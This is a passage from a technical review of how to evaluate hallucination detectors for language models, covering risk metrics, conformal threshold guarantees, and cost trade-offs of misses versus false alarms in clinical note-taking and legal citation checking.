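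Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of false answers given by the number of all outputs, including those withheld. The area under this new curve is AUGRC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

Accuracy here is the share of correct answers before the system withholds any. C and D both have an AUGRC of 0.21. With a base rate of 2% and an AUROC of 0.90, AUGRC is 0.00216, so about 22 of every 10,000 questions would get a false answer, averaged over all levels of coverage. That number would be 100 with random scores and 2 with a perfect ranking.

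In tests of 13 scoring methods on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. But when detectors score the same answers, accuracy is fixed, and the formula makes AUGRC rank them exactly as AUROC does, so it can't separate C from D either. AUGRC is more useful when the models differ as well as the detectors. AURC's heavy weight on confident errors is useful if a system answers only when it is nearly certain, because those errors then dominate what people see. For other uses, Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area over only the relevant part of the curve.

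### Selective answering on SimpleQA

Obeso and colleagues tested their method of halting flagged answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using probes trained to leave the model's writing almost unchanged. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of questions Llama-3.3-70B answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%.

Multiplying the two percentages gives the number of answers of each kind per 1,000 questions.

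| | Correct, before | Correct, after | False, before | False, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

The probes removed 80–87% of the false answers, but also 46–71% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that meaningfully reducing hallucinations currently means losing about half of the correct answers, which makes the method impractical where people expect a system to be helpful as well as accurate. Even after these removals, half of Llama-3.3-70B's remaining answers were false.

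A similar probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the same model's answers to TriviaQA, also a set of short questions. Part of the gap may come from the TriviaQA test, which included only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times and left out those with mixed results. An operator who chose this detector for its AUROC on TriviaQA would have had little warning of the loss of correct answers on SimpleQA.

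### When the detector itself abstains

A detector can also decline to give a verdict, and a tester has to decide how to count those cases. Kim and colleagues scored their own citation checker, bibtex-updater, in three ways on the HALLMARK benchmark. The checker found too little in the databases to decide on 154 of 1,119 references, so its coverage was 86%. The precision figures in the table assume a base rate of 2%.

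| Undecided references | Recall | FPR | F1 | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.992 | 0.056 | 0.971 | 27% |
| Counted as genuine | 0.820 | 0.051 | 0.880 | 25% |
| Counted as flagged | 0.987 | 0.140 | 0.937 | 13% |

The three rows describe the same verdicts. Leaving out the undecided references raises recall to 99% because about 100 of them were hallucinated and no longer count as misses. A conference that let undecided references through would get the results in the middle row. If its staff checked them instead, they would have the workload in the bottom row, with nearly three times as many genuine references to check.

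A checker could abstain on every reference but one, get that one right, and score perfectly. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues report coverage beside any score that excludes abstentions, along with the score when every abstention counts as a flag. Software errors can also make a score look better than it should. DeepSeek-R1's FPR appeared to fall from 0.623 on one set of references to 0.320 on another, but 180 of the 831 requests on the second set had ended in errors and were left out of the calculation.

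Abstention can also bring a real improvement if a detector's confidence is informative. When Kim and colleagues removed the 10% of references on which each model was least sure, Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate fell from 0.154 to 0.098, while DeepSeek-V3.2's barely changed, from 0.702 to 0.699. However, the number of abstentions depends partly on the prompt. Rewording the prompt raised Claude Sonnet's share of undecided references from 2.0% to 8.7%.

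### Thresholds with a guarantee

A limit on selective risk, like one on false alarms, holds only approximately on new data. Risk-control methods add a margin for this uncertainty.

The best-known method is conformal risk control, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The operator labels n answers and, for each threshold, counts the number m that are false but let through. The operator then picks the threshold that withholds the fewest answers while keeping (m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) at or below the target. This rule is a special case of the formula in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026). With 1,000 labelled answers and a target of 1%, the system may let through at most nine false ones.

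A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) guarantees that the chance of a new question getting a false answer, averaged over the possible calibration samples, is at most 1%. The guarantee requires that the new question be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that their order carries no information, and that a stricter threshold never increase the loss from any answer.

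That is a limit on generalised risk, the share of all questions that get a false answer. If the system answers a fifth of its questions, a 1% limit allows 5% of the answers it gives to be false. Selective risk doesn't satisfy the theorem's last condition, because withholding more answers can raise it. With Detector C, selective risk rises from 25% to 100% as the number of answers given falls from four to one.

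Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a procedure that limits selective risk directly:

1. Choose a target for selective risk and an acceptable chance of missing it, δ, which Kotte sets at 10%.
2. Score and label a sample of answers from the source the system will serve.
3. Start with the strictest threshold that lets through at least 20 answers. Take the error rate among them and add a margin of √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m), where m is now the number of answers let through.
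4. If the total is within the target, loosen the threshold one step and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
5. If no threshold passes, certify nothing.

At most 10% of calibration samples would then lead to a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds the target. This guarantee applies only to the average over all answers given, not to any one answer or kind of question.

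The margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 answers, and certifying a 1% risk would take about 15,000 answers without an error. Other bounds need fewer answers. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, use exact binomial probabilities to certify software that identifies molecules. With such a bound, 230 answers without an error would be enough to certify a 1% risk at a single threshold, although checking many thresholds takes more.

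No bound can help if the model is wrong too often. Even a perfect detector, withholding only false answers, must withhold at least

(base rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

of all the model's answers. Kotte's 72-billion-parameter model made errors at a rate of 24% when picking out names in news text, so a 10% target requires withholding at least 15.6% of its output. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the simple margin certified 51 of them and the best alternative 80, mostly because the base rate was above the target.

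The same formula shows how far a real detector falls short of a perfect one. A perfect detector would match B's selective risk of 0.24% by withholding only 1.8% of the answers, while B withholds 16.5%. On SimpleQA, the probe withheld 75% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers to reach an error rate that a perfect detector could have reached by withholding 45%.

Researchers have adapted these methods to provide other guarantees. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) guarantees a detector's average recall by calibrating only on hallucinated answers, whereas a false-alarm limit is set by calibrating on correct ones. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, use a single score to decide whether to release an answer, abstain or escalate it. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, shows that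 answering only when confidence is high doesn't in general limit the rate of hallucinations, and adds a test that identifies questions for which an acceptable rate can't be achieved.

For long answers, a system can delete doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole text. This can satisfy the guarantee, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that it often leaves responses incomplete or unhelpful. Coverage doesn't reflect this loss if every shortened response counts as an answer.

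### When the data shift

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration sample. Selective risk is particularly sensitive to changes in the base rate of hallucination. If 20% of the answers in the worked example were hallucinated and B's recall and FPR stayed the same, its selective risk would rise from 0.24% to 2.9%, and its coverage would fall to 70%.

Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer did no better at any of seven adjustment speeds, though it cut violations from 60% to 4% in a test where the data changed gradually.

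A monitor that received the correct label for every output certified none of the 16 transfers. That was the right response, and the monitor wasn't simply being cautious, since it released 65–97% of the outputs where the target was achievable. However, few operators could supply those labels, because the purpose of a runtime detector is to avoid having people check every answer.

### Errors of unequal harm

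Selective risk gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong opening time. Suppose again that 20 of the 200 false answers concern doses, that detector A catches 5 of these and detector B catches 18, and that a wrong dose does 50 times as much harm as any other error. A nearly halves the error rate among the answers people see, from 2% to 1.06%, but it reduces the average harm per answer by only 25%, while B reduces it by 88%.

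Defenders of the abstention view can reply that selective risk doesn't have to count every error equally. Jürgens and colleagues define it for any loss suited to the task, and Traub and colleagues say a good summary measure must allow the same choice. A tester can assign a loss of 1 to a wrong dose and 0.02 to any other false answer, then report the average loss among the answers given.

The reply works better for measurement than for guarantees. On that scale, A's average loss is 0.0018. Even with all 9,410 of its remaining answers labelled, Kotte's simple margin would be 0.0126, seven times the quantity it is supposed to limit. Someone also has to set the weights by judging how much worse a wrong dose is, and expected cost requires the same judgement.

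## How costly misses and false alarms are in healthcare

Clinicians use language models to draft visit notes, summarise records, describe medical images and explain results to patients. A miss in this work can put a wrong dose or finding into someone's record. When a clinician checks each flag before anything changes, a false alarm often requires only a second look, so the common assumption that the cost ratio in healthcare is high is reasonable. But the ratio may be so low that a detector does more harm than good if software deletes flagged text automatically.

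### What happens after each error

Some of the best-documented misses come from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to report errors in drafts from July and August 2024. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the three recorded physical examinations for telephone calls, where none could have taken place.

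A clinician is supposed to read and sign each note, so the expected cost of a miss is the harm the error could do multiplied by the chance that nobody corrects it. That chance isn't negligible. Physicians made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 drafts for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, though some of those drafts may have needed none. Patients are less able to notice errors. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes software that rewrites heart-scan reports in plain language. One of the rewritten reports wrongly implied treatment with a pacemaker, which a cardiologist would probably spot at once but a patient might not.

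The least harmful false alarm only makes a clinician reread a correct sentence. A more harmful one delays treatment while someone looks for confirmation, and the most harmful removes a correct warning. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Depending on the model, the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. A detector that deletes a correct recommendation creates an omission, the most common kind of severe error in the study.

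*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) reports figures that allow a rough estimate of the cost ratio when a detector automatically deletes the sentences it flags. Fifty doctors compared notes drafted by GPT-4 with transcripts of mock primary-care consultations and called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They rated 44% of the hallucinated sentences as major errors, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. If deleting a correct sentence does as much harm as an average omission, a miss is about 2.6 times as likely as a false alarm to result in a major error.

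That isn't enough to justify letting Detector A from the worked example, which has a recall of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.05, delete the sentences it flags. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences. Among 10,000 sentences, Detector A would delete about 74 hallucinated ones, including 32 major errors. It would also delete about 493 correct sentences, and 82 of those deletions would be major omissions. The true balance may be worse, because the facts GPT-4 included in its notes were probably more important than the ones it left out. If a clinician rechecked each flagged sentence instead, most false alarms would only take a little time, and the ratio would be far higher.

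### Measured rates depend on the reviewer

A hospital also needs a base rate to apply a cost ratio, and published rates for clinical text vary widely. Taylor and colleagues had physicians review 356 drafts of notes from their own visits and grade each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on chest X-rays. It counted hallucinations by keyword matching and used a language model to grade their severity. In the table, serious errors are those graded 4 or 5 in Taylor and colleagues' study, major errors in Asgari and colleagues' study, and hallucinations with direct clinical impact in *HalluCXR*.

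| | Unit | Any hallucination | Serious hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Visit note | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence in a note | 1.47% | 0.65% |
| *HalluCXR* | Chest X-ray output | 61.9–82.3% | 36.4–80.2% |

The rates vary partly because their units differ, since a note has many sentences. The three studies also used different models and tasks, and none of these rates should be applied to a current product. Asgari and colleagues, who worked for a company that sells an AI scribe, tested a 2023 version of GPT-4.

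The measured failure rate can depend as much on the reviewer's standard of proof as on the software. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed failure, including omissions, in 31.3% of 565 notes. When they reviewed a fifth of the notes again with the same AI reviewer but a more lenient standard, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Across the standards they tried, the share of sampled notes judged to contain a failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

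A doctor may expect a note to name a condition that the symptoms clearly suggest, even if nobody named it aloud. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict grounding criteria don't distinguish such clinical inferences from fabrication. A detector that applies those criteria will flag these inferences, which a clinician would consider false alarms but the test's reference labels may count as correct detections.

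The definition of an error also affects whether using a detector costs less than checking every note. Suppose hallucinations were as common as Fox and colleagues' failures, and Detector B kept its recall of 0.90 and FPR of 0.15. At a base rate of 28%, checking every note would cost less than using B only if a miss cost more than about 22 times as much as a false alarm. At 97%, checking every note would cost less even if a miss cost only a third as much as a false alarm. A hospital therefore has to decide what counts as an error before it can use a cost ratio to choose a detector.

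Counting only serious errors, by contrast, raises the break-even cost ratio between a miss and a false alarm. At the 11.5% rate that Taylor and colleagues found for all hallucinations, B has a lower expected cost than A if a miss is worse than 1.9 false alarms. At the 2.5% rate for serious ones, a miss must be worse than 9.6 false alarms, assuming that both detectors keep the same error rates. A serious miss is also worse than an average one, so the actual ratio may still easily exceed 9.6.

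### How grades become weights

Severity grades rank errors, but calculating expected cost requires knowing how much worse one grade is than another. Asgari and colleagues adapted a five-level severity table from medical-device safety, ranging from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients. They combined severity with the likelihood of each error to assign a risk category, which doesn't show how many minor injuries would be as bad as one death.

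Taylor and colleagues converted severity grades into numbers. For each type of error, a note starts with one point and loses 0.2 points per grade of severity. Five notes with one grade 1 error each therefore lose as many points in total as one note with a grade 5 error. An irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer is a grade 1 error, and a false instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, is a grade 5 error. The score was meant to summarise note quality, and few clinicians would accept it as a measure of relative harm.

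The choice of weights can change which detector looks better. The table compares two invented detectors, G and H, on the 41 hallucinations that physicians graded in Taylor and colleagues' study. Both detectors raise the same number of false alarms, but G catches more hallucinations overall, while H catches more of the dangerous ones. The linear weights rise by 0.2 per grade, and the doubling weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

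| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | All misses | Linear cost | Doubling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 8 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 3 | | | |
| Missed by G | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 8.4 | 94 |
| Missed by H | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 9.0 | 56 |

G is better if every miss counts equally, and slightly better with linear weights. H is much better if each grade is twice as bad as the one below it. With only three grade 5 errors in 356 notes, catching or missing one of them could also decide the result of a real comparison.

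Giving more weight to high-harm questions can make a system look better. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) sorted medical image questions into harm tiers and measured how much of the harm-weighted workload a system could answer within a fixed error limit. Models were less accurate on the high-harm questions in two datasets, SLAKE and PATH-VQA, but more accurate on them in a third, GMAI-MMBench, where steeper weights therefore increased the share of the workload they could answer. No clinical expert validated the tiers, and the weights were only illustrative.

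Graders also disagree about severity. In a blind test by Fox and colleagues, a physician's grades matched those from their written rubric on 14 of 20 items and differed by one grade on the rest. If weights double with each grade, a one-grade difference doubles or halves the weight of a miss. *HalluCXR* reports that its model's grades were within one of human grades in 97.1% of cases. Since the top grade on its scale is 3, these cases could include many disagreements about whether an error was severe.

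Wu and colleagues called a harm severe only if all three physicians who rated it did so, and otherwise lowered the rating by one level. This prevents one unusually worried physician from determining the result, but it also gives less weight to an error that two of the three consider severe.

### When checking everything is cheapest

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* shows how a very high rate of hallucination can undermine the case for using a detector at all. It tested nine detection methods on five vision-language models' answers to questions about 366 images of the digestive tract, with 12 questions per image. An automated grader scored each answer against an expert-verified one and counted anything short of a perfect score as a hallucination. By that standard, between 44.1% and 76.5% of the answers were hallucinated.

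ReXTrust, a classifier that uses a model's activations, had the highest AUROC on all five models. It had the advantage of training on labelled answers to questions about the same kinds of image. Several other methods rely on uncertainty or disagreement between repeated answers, which doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Shown the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine, Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples. SelfCheckGPT gave that answer a score of only 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1. About a fifth of Lingshu-32B's hallucinated answers were consistent in this way.

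The benchmark paper recommends favouring recall when a clinician reviews flagged answers, on the grounds that an unnecessary flag is preferable to a miss. It suggests a recall of 80% and says ReXTrust should have acceptable precision there, but doesn't report its precision or FPR at that threshold. The FPR can't be inferred from ReXTrust's AUROC of about 0.80 on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, which is compatible with almost any FPR at that recall. Precision would be a weak test in any case, because 74% of that model's answers were hallucinated, so flagging answers at random would give 74% precision.

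Even a detector with 80% recall and no false alarms might not be worth using. Of 1,000 answers from MedGemma-4B, 765 would be hallucinated and 235 correct. Checking every answer would mean 235 needless checks, while the detector would miss 153 hallucinations. Checking every answer therefore costs less if a miss costs more than 1.5 times as much as a needless check. The last column of the table gives this break-even ratio for each model.

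| Model | Hallucinated answers | ReXTrust AUROC | Best other AUROC | Check everything above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 0.930 | 0.595 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.0% | 0.799 | 0.563 | 1.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.1% | 0.904 | 0.809 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 57.3% | 0.905 | 0.763 | 3.7 |
| Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 0.914 | 0.747 | 6.3 |

At a base rate of 2%, and again with no false alarms, using the detector would be better than checking every answer as long as a miss was less than 245 times as bad as a needless check. With the endoscopy models, any false alarms would lower the ratios in the table further. But if someone who can read the images has to check every answer, the model saves little work. A hospital faced with these base rates should look for a better model before choosing a threshold.

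The case for checking everything depends on the strict labels. According to the benchmark paper, an answer can be technically imprecise but clinically acceptable, and counting such answers as errors inflates the base rate. The paper also describes errors about polyps and the edges of removed tissue as more dangerous than naming the wrong part of the bowel. Recall on those more dangerous errors would be a better guide to patient safety than 80% recall across all 12 questions.

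### Alert fatigue and effective recall

Advice to favour recall assumes that clinicians will act on the extra flags. Hospitals' long experience with clinical decision support, software that warns prescribers about allergies and drug interactions, suggests they may not. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, clinicians at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% and warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook alerts that could prevent harm.

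A high override rate alone doesn't prove this, because clinicians should override most alerts if most are irrelevant. For choosing a threshold, it is more useful to know whether clinicians respond less well when they receive more alerts.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, that 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York received between January 2010 and June 2013. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in the acceptance rate. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for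 the same patient in the same year.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline steadily over time. This suggests the number and repetitiveness of alerts matter more than a busy schedule or gradual boredom. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relation between alert volume and override rates across studies. Their study was also observational, so clinicians with more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians already accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so more alerts could reduce acceptance only slightly.

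None of these alerts concerned hallucinations, but the problem is similar enough that evaluators should measure what people do with flags. Effective recall is recall multiplied by the chance that someone acts correctly on a flag raised for a hallucination. Suppose, using invented rates, that clinicians handle 95% of Detector A's true flags correctly but only 50% of Detector B's, because B produces 1,650 flags per 10,000 answers and A produces 590. A's effective recall is then 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475, and B's is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. Of the 200 hallucinations in the worked example, clinicians would correct 95 with A and 90 with B, even though B has much higher recall.

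B needs a handling rate above about 53% to correct more hallucinations than A. If handling fell from 95% in the same proportion as acceptance differed between Ancker and colleagues' two groups, B's rate would be about 56%. Clinicians using B would then correct about six more hallucinations than those using A, but they would also get 980 more false alarms. B would be worthwhile only if a miss cost at least about 160 times as much as a false alarm, compared with 12.25 times when people handle every flag correctly. Even if ignored false alarms cost nothing, a miss would have to cost about 58 times as much as a false alarm for B to break even. The calculation extrapolates far from an observational result, but it shows how sensitive the choice of detector is to the handling rate, which detector tests rarely include.

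An operator may be able to raise the handling rate without lowering recall on dangerous errors. Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeated alerts for the same patient. A detector could similarly flag a disputed diagnosis once instead of every time it appears in a record summary. It could also use a lower threshold for doses than for harmless details, so clinicians see fewer flags they have good reason to ignore.

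Flags might also change how carefully clinicians read unflagged text. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may accept errors from a system they have learned to trust. If they treat unflagged text as already checked, each miss is more likely to reach the patient, so its expected cost rises. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) notes that a low editing rate can mean good drafts, superficial review or excessive trust, and recommends random audits of the review itself. With reference labels for the audited text, a hospital could estimate the handling rate and see whether clinicians had become less careful with unflagged passages.

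### Asking clinicians for a cost ratio

Doctors can state a cost ratio for a diagnostic test by saying how many people they would test to help one, as in the biopsy example. For hallucination detectors, this method works best on a narrow task, such as checking flagged drug doses. Asking about hallucinations in general would be much less informative, because a doctor can't sensibly give the same answer for an invented allergy and an irrelevant detail.

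Misses and false alarms can also affect different people. A needless biopsy and a missed cancer both harm the patient, so a doctor can weigh two outcomes for the same person. A false alarm about a note may only waste a clinician's time, which severity scales seldom include. Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider medical harm to the patient and to ignore financial and system-level harm. Their ratings cover both harmful recommendations and omissions of useful ones, so they could help set the ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm for a detector that deletes advice. The ratings can't be used to work out how many minutes of needless checking would be as bad as one severe error.

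Clinicians may also check fewer flags in practice than they say they would. A pharmacist who says they would check 20 flags to find one wrong dose may check the first few carefully and dismiss the rest. Evaluators should therefore state the expected number of flags per shift when they ask clinicians how many checks are acceptable, and then run a trial with known errors inserted. The question gives the cost ratio, and the trial measures the handling rate. Combining them in one number would make it hard to tell whether clinicians thought the errors unimportant or were overwhelmed.

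Some people reject trading serious harm against convenience. In a scheme they describe as unvalidated, Wang and Wang propose stop rules for hospitals, under which a serious uncorrected error could require suspending a system and investigating, even if the system was beneficial on average. A stop rule can protect patients from a system whose good averages hide its failures, but it can't be used to set a detector's threshold, because any detector with a recall below 1 may eventually miss a serious error. Lowering the threshold to prevent that will at some point produce more flags than clinicians can check properly.

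## How costly misses and false alarms are in law and finance

Some errors in law and finance have a known monetary cost, such as the fine a judge imposes on a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case, or the amount a bank loses on a payment it should have refused. These figures should make the cost ratio easier to state than in healthcare, where severity grades don't convert into hours of checking. But a fine is only part of the damage from a miss, and the person who sets the threshold often doesn't pay for the error.

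### What an invented citation costs

In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, records ten of them. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. According to the legal-software company Vaquill (2026), it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. More than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), but most involve people representing themselves. A separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October. Cases may be becoming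 less frequent, since *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

Most fines for filing hallucinated material in court are small. The 50 most recent decisions in a copy of Charlotin's database from 8 May 2026 cover about two weeks. Lawyers filed the hallucinated material in 18 of them and self-represented litigants in 28. Nine of the lawyers' cases list a monetary penalty, with a median of $2,500 and a maximum of $17,200. None of the self-represented litigants' cases lists one, and most of those litigants received a warning. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which all recorded monetary sanctions total just over $1.15 million. Spread over the 1,100 US cases from 2025 and the first half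 of 2026, that would average about $1,000 per case.

The other consequences can be much worse. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist, and he filed more false citations after the court questioned him about the first ones. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a decision on the merits. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. A court in Illinois fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

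Some lawyers receive lighter penalties. A Louisiana judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations in one motion, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says that some lawyers win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules in one brief but fined only two of them. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the third had received the filing at the last minute.

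To estimate the expected penalty for a miss, an evaluator has to multiply these amounts by the chance that someone notices the error. The database can't supply that chance because it contains only errors that a court noticed. Penalties also don't rise in proportion to the number of errors. In the two weeks covered by the 50 decisions, one lawyer paid $2,500 for seven invented cases and another paid the same for three.

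If a court punishes the filing as a whole and not each invented citation, recall per citation is a poor guide to the cost avoided. If a detector catches 90% of invented citations, independently of one another, it has a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) of catching all of them in a brief that contains 14. A lawyer who deletes the flagged citations and files the rest will therefore probably still face a sanction. But a lawyer who checks the whole brief after any flag would be almost certain to find the problem, even with a detector that catches only half of invented citations. That weaker detector would offer much less protection for a brief with one invented citation, because it would raise no flag half the time.

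### Invented authorities and misread ones

Courts distinguish between cases that don't exist and real cases that a filing describes wrongly. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, covered in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case wasn't at the cited location and had nothing to do with her point. He didn't count real cases with a wrong volume or page number, or cases whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised, although he called the mischaracterised citations grossly misleading.

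A lookup can catch nearly all the errors he counted. The judge said a manual check would have exposed any of them instantly. Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers a free tool that finds the case at a given citation, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. The user still has to compare names, because an invented citation can point to the page of an unrelated real case. A lookup also raises false alarms when a page number is mistyped or, as in the HALLMARK tests, when the database lacks a genuine record. Searching for the case by name resolves many of these false alarms, and correcting a wrong page number is useful anyway. Looking up every citation takes so little effort that a lawyer doesn't need a detector to choose which ones to check.

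Misread cases are harder to catch because the citation is genuine. Hicks says finding them takes a careful read of the cited case. Checking whether a later court has overturned a case takes a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Software can check a quotation by searching the text of the opinion, so about a quarter of the recorded errors needed legal judgement to detect. The true share may be higher, since judges and opponents are more likely to overlook a subtle misreading than a case they can't find.

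The Illinois brief contained both kinds of error. The firm's lead counsel argued that only one of the brief's 58 cited cases was false. The opposing lawyers then identified 14 places where cited cases didn't support the point, including invented quotations and holdings. Looking up the citations would have caught the nonexistent case but missed most of the other errors.

A detector could help by directing a lawyer to the citations most likely to be misread, but only if the lawyer may leave the others unread. The judge in *Flycatcher* held that submitting cases without reading them would itself have broken Rule 11, the federal rule that makes lawyers responsible for what they sign. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions court rules that require anyone filing to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Under these duties, a person must check every citation,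 which is equivalent to setting the detector's threshold to zero.

Expected cost can also favor checking every answer. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve their sources hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If Detector B from the worked example kept its recall of 0.90 and FPR of 0.15, reading every answer's sources would have a lower expected cost than relying on B if a miss cost more than about 42 times as much as a needless check at the 17% rate, or about 17 times as much at the 33% rate. A lawyer who risks losing a client's case could easily judge a miss to be that costly.

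Lawyers who have to read every case anyway can still use a detector as a second check. A false alarm then means rereading a case, which takes less time than reading a new one, so the cost ratio is higher and a lower threshold makes sense. The danger is that lawyers may rely on the detector instead of reading the cases themselves. The *Flycatcher* lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. In Louisiana, a law clerk found false quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

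### The price of the last few hallucinations

No lawyer reads each answer from a chatbot that advises the public, so the choice of detector matters more there. In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that helps people in India with consumer complaints. It retrieves passages from a legal collection and answers with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Legal experts held 115 conversations with it, averaging about seven turns and four hallucinations each.

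The HalluDetect detector works in three stages. It first retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot used, summarises the conversation so far, and has a language model list statements that lack support. The model then grades each statement's severity from 1 to 5, and those below 4 are discarded. Finally, HalluDetect compiles the remaining statements with a reason for each flag. In one conversation, the first stage listed a consumer court's name and location, its phone numbers and a closing offer of further help. The second stage graded the name and location 4, the numbers 5 and the offer 1, so it discarded only the offer.

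Anaokar and colleagues compared two versions of HalluDetect against HHEM 2.1 and LettuceDetect, both of which judge one answer at a time. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Misses per 100 hallucinations | False alarms per 100 hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 1.7 | 254 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.31 | 0.97 | 3.1 | 220 |
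| HalluDetect (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.54 | 0.94 | 5.7 | 79 |
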